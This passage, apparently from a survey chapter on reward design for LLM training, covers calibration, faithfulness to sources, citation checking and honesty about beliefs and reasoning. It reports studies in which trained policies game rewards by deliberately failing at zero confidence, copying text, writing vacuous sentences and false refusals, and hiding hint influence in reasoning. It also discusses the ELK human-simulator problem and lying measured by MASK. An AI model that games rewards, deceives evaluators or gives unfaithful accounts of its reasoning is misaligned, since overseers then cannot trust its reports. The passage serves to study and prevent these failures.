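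In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and test for it in training. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with different rewards. In the modified version of HotpotQA, some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Questions | Correctness only | With squared-error penalty | With doubled penalty |
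|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the penalty made the policy lose about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, in line with the formula. It sometimes gave up, with replies such as "Unknown" at zero confidence. A developer could overlook this selective failure because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the policy improves on the questions it still tries.

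The formula doesn't explain why the policy stopped answering even the easy questions on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Replying "Unknown" at zero confidence works for any question, so the policy may have generalized it too far. That would fit Yue and Vance's finding that policies carry over what they can express as a general rule.

On BigMath, by contrast, the doubled penalty did no visible harm, even on hard problems with an average accuracy of 32%. That average may combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it almost never solves, and the model would gain little or nothing by failing either kind on purpose. Tan and colleagues do not determine when the hacking occurs.

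### Conditions for a reward that can't be hacked this way

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call a reward non-hackable if it meets these conditions:

- Stating a higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
- Whatever the true chance of success $p$, stating $c = p$ gives the highest expected reward.
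- The expected reward of an honest policy, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, never falls as $p$ rises.

They prove that, for smooth $f$ and $g$, these conditions hold exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \leq 0 \;\text{ for } 0<c<1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \geq g(0),$$

where $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are the limits as the confidence approaches zero.

The equation on the left ensures that confidence is reported honestly, because the expected reward for an answer with success chance $p$ is then highest at $c = p$. The inequality on the right prevents deliberate failure. When the equation holds, an honest policy's expected reward changes at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$ as its chance of success increases. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, this rate is never negative if it isn't negative at $p = 0$.

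A developer can therefore detect the incentive to fail by checking whether a wrong answer earns more than a right one at zero confidence. With the ordinary squared-error penalty, both earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. Multiplying the ordinary penalty by any factor up to 1 doesn't create this incentive.

A reward for correctness alone also meets the conditions, because it never rewards a wrong answer. But it doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't encourage honesty either. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish a strict version of the conditions, in which an honest confidence gets a higher reward than any other. The ordinary squared-error reward meets the strict version.

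The logarithmic score, another standard proper scoring rule, fails the test. It adds $\ln c$ to the reward for a right answer, and because $\ln c$ falls without limit as $c$ approaches zero, no fixed bonus for correctness can compensate. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on easy questions from modified HotpotQA fell from 62.7% to 20.2%. Damani and colleagues had earlier trained a larger model with this score on similar questions and saw no such collapse. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size. A version of the score with a much smaller weight did not reduce accuracy in Tan and colleagues' runs. That version gives the model an incentive to fail only when confidence is below about 0.5%, and developers can remove the incentive by ruling out confidences that low.

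Meeting the conditions removes the incentive to fail, but accuracy can still fall. One reward that met the strict version reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. It may have given the model too little incentive to keep trying when uncertain, since an honest answer with a 30% chance of success receives about 0.05, compared with 0.09 under the squared-error reward.

Rewards that meet the conditions can also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The squared-error reward penalizes a confidence that is 0.2 too high exactly as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, and the trained models mostly shifted toward the error with the smaller penalty.

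### Calibrated to whom?

In all these formulas, $p$ is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which equals the probability that the answer is right only if the grader makes no mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, for example, a lenient judge accepted many wrong answers. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts with the squared-error reward would learn to state how likely the judge is to accept each answer. Its confidence would look well calibrated in any test using the same judge.

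Open-ended questions often have no answer key. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests estimating correctness from how often a model's own samples agree. As with Yue and Vance's votes, a policy trained this way could be very confident in a mistake it makes every time.

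## Can faithfulness to a source be faked when the grader holds the source?

To reward faithfulness, a developer needs only a document, and can usually give the grader the same one that the policy read. The developer often lacks the right answers needed to reward calibration.

An answer is faithful if a given document supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. An answer that repeats an error in a leaflet is faithful but not factual, and correcting the error from memory would make it factual but no longer faithful. Faithfulness is the natural goal for a search assistant that reports what its sources say, and factuality for a chatbot that answers without documents. To check the chatbot's answers, the checker has to find its own evidence, usually by searching the web.

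### How checkers test a long answer

A long answer can contain one false statement among many true ones, so checkers test it in pieces. Some test each sentence, and others use a language model to extract single claims. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims. The reward is the share of pieces that pass.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a 7-billion-parameter checker that reads a passage and a sentence and estimates the probability $g$ that the passage supports the sentence. If the source is long, the program splits it into chunks and keeps the highest probability from any chunk. For an answer with sentences $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and source passages $P$, the reward is

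$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[g(y_s, P) \geq 0.5\big].$$

A sentence can fail this test because the source contradicts it or doesn't address it. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, separate the two cases when they score a model's reasoning. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, so a remark such as "Wait" scores higher than an error. They also reward a correct final answer.

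### Why copying raises the reward

The source almost always supports a sentence that a policy copies from it. Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are copied, and as authored otherwise.

Suppose a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences are copied, and the checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied ones and $s_a$ of the authored ones. The reward is the average of these two rates, weighted by how many sentences of each kind the answer has:

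$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, the reward rises linearly with the share copied, even if the model gets no better at writing supported sentences of its own. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, and the checker rejected 4.2% of its copied sentences and 15.3% of its authored ones. At those rates, the average reward is 0.847 for an answer with no copying and 0.958 for a fully copied one.

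Human labels show the same gap. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves. Even a perfect checker would therefore reward copying, so copying is a case of trivial satisfaction rather than verifier error.

### What a policy learns from this reward

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 3,689 questions with source passages. They first used the reward alone, then added a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model, and finally added a penalty on copied words. They set the copy penalty to the measured gap $s_c - s_a$ so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one.

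The table shows results on separate ASQA questions. An authored sentence is vacuous if the checker still accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the policy's answer.

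| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Words per answer | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Trained with the reward alone, the policy came close to the maximum by copying more and writing very little. By the end of training, 81% of its answers contained no authored sentences. Short answers can score higher because the reward is the share of sentences that are supported. If an answer has two supported sentences and one unsupported one, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the reward from 0.67 to 1.

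Llama-3.1-8B gamed the same reward differently. It copied only 5% of its words and converged on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Its outputs had the rewarded property but were useless, like those of a policy that gives wrong answers to match a stated confidence of zero.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the policy then refused almost two thirds of the questions.

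### When the checker has the passages but not the question

A typical refusal read "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question," which was often false. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, found the answer in the passages for 663 of the 948 ASQA test questions, or 70%. If the policy refused 64.5% of all questions, at least 34% of all questions must have received a false refusal. The average reward was 8 points below the maximum, so these false refusals must have earned at least three quarters of the full reward on average.

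Two features of the checker probably explain why it accepted them. It receives the passages and one sentence, but not the question, so it can't determine what "this question" refers to. It also scores a long source in chunks and keeps the highest score, so a statement that something is missing can score high if any one chunk lacks it.

A perfect checker would still pass copied and vacuous sentences, but it would reject these refusals. Whether a refusal is justified depends on both the passages and the question, and the checker had only the passages. This fits the prediction that verifiers err when they lack one of the things a property relates, though it also shows that a developer can supply the obvious one and overlook another.

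### Crediting only what the model wrote

Pham and colleagues propose a reward called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is authored, not copied.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

The credit for a sentence that passes also depends on the checker's confidence $p$. The credit is $1 - \ln p/\ln 0.5$, which is 0.26 when $p$ is 0.6 and 0.85 when $p$ is 0.9. A refusal that the checker would accept from the question alone earns nothing, which closes the loophole described above.

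The method also makes GRPO compare sentences instead of whole answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. In samples from the untrained models, it would have barely distinguished copied sentences from good ones, reinforcing 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the authored, non-vacuous, supported ones. These figures exclude sentences that GRPO would have left unchanged because their answer's reward equalled the group average. The method instead compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in the group, so a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage, whatever the rest of its answer contains.

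The team tested the method on four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and five question sets, three of which were not used in training. In the median case, the share of authored sentences that Gemma-4-31B labeled unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. After training, Qwen3.5-9B copied 29% of its words on ASQA and refused 0.2% of the questions. Its answers were slightly longer than before, and its exact-match score was almost the same.

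Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found a smaller one. For each of 250 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after it. The unsupported share fell by a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%, whereas Gemma had measured a 38% reduction on the same questions. The gain in overall quality is also uncertain. Two language models compared whole answers and preferred the trained model's to the original's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, which is about even, but both rated every alternative training method below the new one.

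Both extra tests were necessary. Without the copy test, an average of 33% of the words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers were copied, more than before training, compared with 22% when the test was included. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The copy test compares only strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. For example, one source described Linux as "very much like UNIX", and the trained model's answer called it "very similar to UNIX". Even among authored sentences, there is an incentive to stay close to the source, since the checker accepted 91% of those closest to its wording but only 75% of the least similar. The models did not visibly exploit this during training, as near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

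A more serious limitation is that the reward doesn't encourage the model to say when the passages lack an answer. The trained model answered most of the questions that the original had rightly refused. On 181 such questions, Gemma preferred the trained model's answer to the refusal only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half.

### True facts that do not answer the question

A factuality checker with web access has the same weakness if it tests each claim for accuracy but not relevance. In the answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes, for example, the padding about immigration law was correct and could pass a web search.

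Chen and colleagues measured this effect by training Llama-3.1-8B with different parts of their reward. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality. All figures are averages over six test sets.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
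|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail improved precision and detail further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the policy added true general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who watched only the two factuality measures would have chosen this version. Adding a reward for relevance instead of detail raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

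The team's main model used this combination of precision and relevance, with no weight on detail. Even rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, although the team had warned that it could make answers less detailed. The formula may have contributed to this increase, since adding a true claim always raises the score. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer because the policy made fewer unsupported ones.

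The relevance term works because it brings the question into the comparison. But its grader is a language model that compares two answers without a reference, so a policy could learn to exploit that grader too. The study also had no human ratings, and its improvement in helpfulness depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

In both training studies, most of the gaming would have earned the reward even from a perfect checker. This supports the prediction that giving a checker the source largely shifts gaming from exploiting the checker's errors to meeting its criterion trivially. But neither team trained a comparable policy against a checker without the source, so the experiments don't measure how much having the source reduced the checker's errors.

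### Citations that exist but do not support their claims

A checker can test each claim by reading the document it cites, but this takes more effort than counting citations or confirming that they exist.

Counting citations without checking them can favour the worse model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* trained a preference model on only the surface features of citations. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had also raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

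A database lookup would catch those fabrications but not a real source that fails to support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common that is in reports that 14 language models wrote after searching the web. For each citation, the study tested whether the link worked, then used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test.

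| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reward for working links would hardly distinguish these models, and a reward for relevance would rank GPT-5.4 just behind Claude Opus 4.5. The link and relevance tests also did not reveal that support for claims declined as searches got longer. When the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while over 95% of links still worked and over 95% of pages were still relevant. Claude Opus 4.6's share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58%.

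Some of these failures may come from how the team matched claims to citations. If several sentences preceded a citation, the program matched all of them to it, though the writer may have meant it to support only the last.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to biomedical research questions. A language model judged 4,649 citations to real papers and rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so the body of the paper may have fully supported some claims that they rated as partly supported.

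Limited access to a paper can also make a checker too strict. In Choi, Guo and colleagues' *CiteGuard* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether a paper was the right citation for a passage of scientific text. It accepted 16% to 17% of the correct citations when it saw only the abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. It accepted no wrong citations in either condition. A policy trained on the abstract-only verdicts would rarely earn a reward for citing correctly, and would have an incentive to choose papers whose abstracts repeat the passage's claim.

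Some developers already reward citation support during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, rewards both citation format and support. The format score is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved text snippet. For the support score, a language model reads the cited snippets and gives each claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The model also judges whether the snippets are relevant and whether uncited claims need a citation. This is a much better check than counting citations, but a claim copied from its snippet would score perfectly.

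### Errors that remain when the checker has the page

Checkers make mistakes even when they have the right document. The checker that supplied Pham and colleagues' reward had a balanced accuracy of 75% (chance is 50%) when compared with human labels on RAGTruth. Gemma-4-31B, which they used to measure the results, reached 81%.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) is a study of mistaken legal citations. The grader read a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, along with the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the point. Verma created errors by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or by changing only the page number.

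The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page usually concerns the same dispute and uses the same legal vocabulary, and the models often accepted that overlap as support. Some wrong pages may have supported the point by chance, since legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, but this disagreement is too small to explain the whole gap.

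In one example, the paragraph quoted a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context". The substituted page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the point appeared explicitly on the page. GPT-5 made a similar false claim about the page's contents in about two thirds of the errors it missed. In 92% of the missed errors where the paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page, so a simple text search could have caught many of them.

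Verma then told the judges to check quotations and not to accept a page merely because it was on topic. With these instructions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.8%, but it also rejected 19.5% of valid citations, up from 13.1%. The stricter instructions made the judges more likely to reject citations in general, including valid ones.

The instructions given to judges can also blur the distinction between topic and support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) asked judges to score relevance and factual support separately. Judges disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on the right topic but did not support the facts, partly because the definition of relevance mentioned supporting information.

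Newer models are still worse at identifying subtle misrepresentation than plain errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations, each paired with the relevant passage from the cited paper. The models had to decide whether each citation was correct and, if not, choose among nine kinds of error. They did worst on errors that require understanding both texts, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. Reasoning before answering raised the average score for naming the error by 13.0 points, but the score for separating correct from incorrect citations by only 1.4.

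These mistakes let a policy earn the reward in ways other than copying. If a judge accepts a page as support because it is on the right topic, the policy can find a relevant source and overstate what it says. The policy can do this with almost any source, so the strategy is more likely to carry over to new questions than one that exploits a judge's isolated mistakes.

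## Can a reward check honesty about a model's own beliefs and reasoning?

To check honesty, a verifier would have to compare an answer with what the model believes. Those beliefs are inside the policy and no document records them, whereas a citation checker can at least open the cited page.

Suppose one model falsely believes that antibiotics shorten a cold, while another has learned that they don't. A parent hopes to hear that antibiotics will help, and both models say they will. The first model is mistaken and the second is lying, but their replies can be identical. An answer key would mark both wrong without distinguishing the mistake from the lie.

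The same problem affects the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before their final answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) describe a model that is asked which culture built temple mounds. It correctly chooses the Mississippian culture, but switches to Hohokam when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. In one version of its reasoning, the model admits that it is deferring to the professor. In another, it says only that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds. The second explanation is made up, but a model that really had confused the two cultures could have written the same sentence.

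### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best-known statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecasts look good. Some sequences would look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in these cases must represent the deception somewhere, and in that sense it knows about it.

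The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on people's answers, and Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator reports what the predictor knows. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

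| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | yes | yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters earn full reward. Adding the third case gives the human simulator a higher reward than the direct translator, because the person's label is wrong and only the simulator matches it. A reward that compares reports with people's judgements can never favour the direct translator.

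### Proposed solutions and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for any conceivable case in which it would fail, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but not that it usually would.

One group of proposals improves the labels. For example, the person operating the vault could try to fool the other observers and then label what really happened. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Giving people AI assistants would improve the labels further, but the reporter can then simulate an assisted person. It will still be wrong about tampering that relies on something the predictor has learned and the assistants can't explain with reasonable resources.

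Another group of proposals penalizes the way a human simulator computes its answers. A direct translator needs only the predictor's conclusion about the diamond, while a human simulator needs the predicted video, so developers could reward reporters that answer early in the predictor's computation. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is not yet determined whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter rewarded for answering early can therefore reply at once that the diamond is safe.

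Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to work out a person's beliefs itself. But the penalty helps only if the training questions make those beliefs hard enough to work out, and the researchers left open how to find such questions.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, even if the diamond is gone in one case. However, a reporter could get this reward by using that state as a source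 of random numbers to pick arbitrarily among the stories that fit the video.

Another proposal penalized sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until no frame shows the movement. The direct translator gives the same answer for the last two attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, a tiny change in its state, such as adding the word "not", can represent a huge change in the world, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

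Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the core argument into a theorem. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, and let $o_M$ and $o_E$ be what the model and the evaluator observe. In simplified notation, the two possible answers are

$$y_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(Y=y \mid o_M), \qquad y_{\text{simulator}} = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\text{evaluator}}(Y=y \mid o_E).$$

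The reward is 1 when the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that maximizes this reward in all circumstances gives the simulator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or one that gives the simulator's answer. So no training method that depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even when every reward in training is correct.

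The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honest models are unlikely. It assumes that training selects models only by their reward, whereas real training may favour one of several models with the same reward, for example because it is simpler. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest feedback based on a model's internals for future work.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model with evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. In use, it asks the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The same ambiguity seems to remain, because training included no ideal evaluator and the model could keep giving answers that the best evaluator used in training would accept.

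### Changing a hint and watching the answer

An experimenter can learn something about a model's reasons by adding a hint to a question, without inspecting the model's internals. If the answer changes, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should acknowledge this. Chua and Evans tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer and had a language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Repeating the hint did not count as acknowledging its influence.

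When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence in 59% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length, did so in 7%, and the highest rate among models without that training was 13%. Results varied widely with the hint. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models changed answers but almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

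The test has limits even before anyone trains on it. Models change 1% to 5% of their answers for no clear reason, so the hint did not cause every switch. The test also covers only the influences the experimenter thought to vary.

Chua and Evans then tested which kind of reasoning an ordinary reward would favour. They collected pairs of responses in which the same model gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response mentioned the hint's influence. They used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to rate each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that left out the influence in 63% of comparisons for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model.

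One likely reason is that a judge reading a single response can't check whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, so an honest admission may look like confusion. If the reward is meant to favour faithful reasoning, this is a verifier error, and the hypothesis predicts such errors when the verifier can't access what the response must be compared with. The evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o was not used to train any of these models. A preference for shorter responses would have done even more harm, favouring the response that hid the hint's influence in 69% of comparisons for Gemini and 82% for Qwen.

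A reward based only on the final answer gives both responses the same score. Chua and Evans suggest this may explain why models trained mainly on such rewards were more faithful, since discussing a hint openly can help a model decide how much to trust it.

That benefit is not guaranteed. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the guess, including when the guess was wrong, but seldom mentioned it.

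Jia and colleagues did not add a reward for admitting this. In their most successful method, only the reasoning part of the response contributes directly to weight updates, which makes it harder for training to strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer. The arithmetic model then mentioned the guess much more often. In the code-repair experiment with lookup tables, the policy still cheated, but its reasoning now usually included the table.

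The effect also extended to hints that were absent from training. As a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model underwent ordinary training on mathematics problems without hints, its reasoning acknowledged less and less often that it had followed a wrong hint. With the modified training, the model followed wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning reflected the hint in roughly 90% of those cases.

### Training for reasoning that predicts behaviour

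Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the hint test into a training signal. They run the policy on a question $x_o$ that contains a hint and on the same question without it, $x_c$. A second language model, the simulator $g$, reads the first question with the policy's reasoning $r_o$ and answer $y_o$, then predicts the policy's answer to the second question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction matches the actual answer $y_c$:

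$$F = \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\big].$$

The verifier can't observe the policy's reasons, but it can observe $y_c$ by running the policy again. The method therefore uses $y_c$, which is closely related to those reasons, in their place.

When the reasoning fails this test, the policy rewrites it to state how the hint affected the answer. Only rewrites that pass the test are kept. Training then makes the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely.

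Hase and Potts measure the result with the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a real influence and how often it correctly reports that there was none. Reasoning that attributed every answer to the hint would score zero, because the second rate would be zero. On four sets of questions, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One of the sets, SNLI, tests whether one sentence implies another. After training, the simulator detected 87% of real influences on SNLI, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

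Training did not make the models harder to influence. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave moral reasons. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, said it would adjust its response to fit her view, and then agreed with her again.

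The training also generalised fairly narrowly. It carried over to new hints in favour of an answer, but much less to hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For a large Qwen model, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour and only from 53% to 57% for hints against. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied pairs of questions, such as one asking for the most of something and another asking for the least. On these pairs, accuracy in predicting the second answer rose by only about 2 points, and skill learned on one kind of pair did not transfer to the other.

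The results on those varied questions also show how training could spoil the measure. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved because the policy's answers had become easier to predict, even without the reasoning. The policy can change its behaviour to fit its reasoning, much as the earlier policy gave wrong answers to justify zero confidence. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by giving more weight to reasoning that helps the simulator more than the answer alone does.

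The training method also matters. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting, the average length of the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words, and the score on unfamiliar hints levelled off at about 67%. With rewriting, the score reached 81% and the length hardly changed. Longer reasoning was probably more likely to mention the hint, so reinforcement learning encouraged length along with faithfulness.

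Even a perfect score would not prove that the reasoning describes the process that produced the answer. A policy could learn which kinds of hint usually sway it and mention them whenever they appear, whether or not they affected the answer. This would help someone predict the model's behaviour, but it would not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Comparing statements with and without pressure

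The MASK benchmark, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, tests whether a model lies rather than whether it hides its reasons. The researchers first ask the model neutral questions to establish what it believes. They then put it in a situation that gives it a motive to say something else, such as speaking for a company with an embarrassing secret. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's own neutral answer, whether or not that answer is true. This lets the researchers measure honesty separately from accuracy, and they found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

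A model's neutral answer is a reasonable stand-in for its belief as long as the model has no incentive to distort it. Rewarding agreement between that answer and the one given under pressure would create such an incentive, because the policy could earn the reward either by telling the truth under pressure or by giving the convenient falsehood in both settings. An answer key for the neutral questions would prevent the second strategy, but only on questions that people can already settle. On the rest, a human simulator, which tells people what they would believe, would pass easily because it would give the same answer in both settings.

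### Rewarding a separate confession

When a single reward covers both the task and the report on it, a policy that admits a shortcut can lose the reward the shortcut earned. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of tasks, but a quarter of the time the training targeted a confession instead. For the confession, the model did the task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. The newsletter concludes that such reports can help detect misbehaviour, while OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept.

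How much a confession reveals depends on what its grader can check. If a model admits that it hard-coded a test's expected outputs, the grader can confirm this by finding them in the code, just as a failing input confirms that a program has a bug. "I followed all the instructions" is harder to confirm, because the grader has to search for violations and may miss some. The grader has nothing to search for if the model says "I believed the source was real," because that claim is about the model's belief.

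Training on confessions could therefore teach a policy to admit what the grader would have found anyway and deny the rest. Such a policy would be another human simulator, with the grader in place of the person watching the video. Separating the rewards removes a reason to hide violations but doesn't give the grader any more information about them.

### Reading the model's activations

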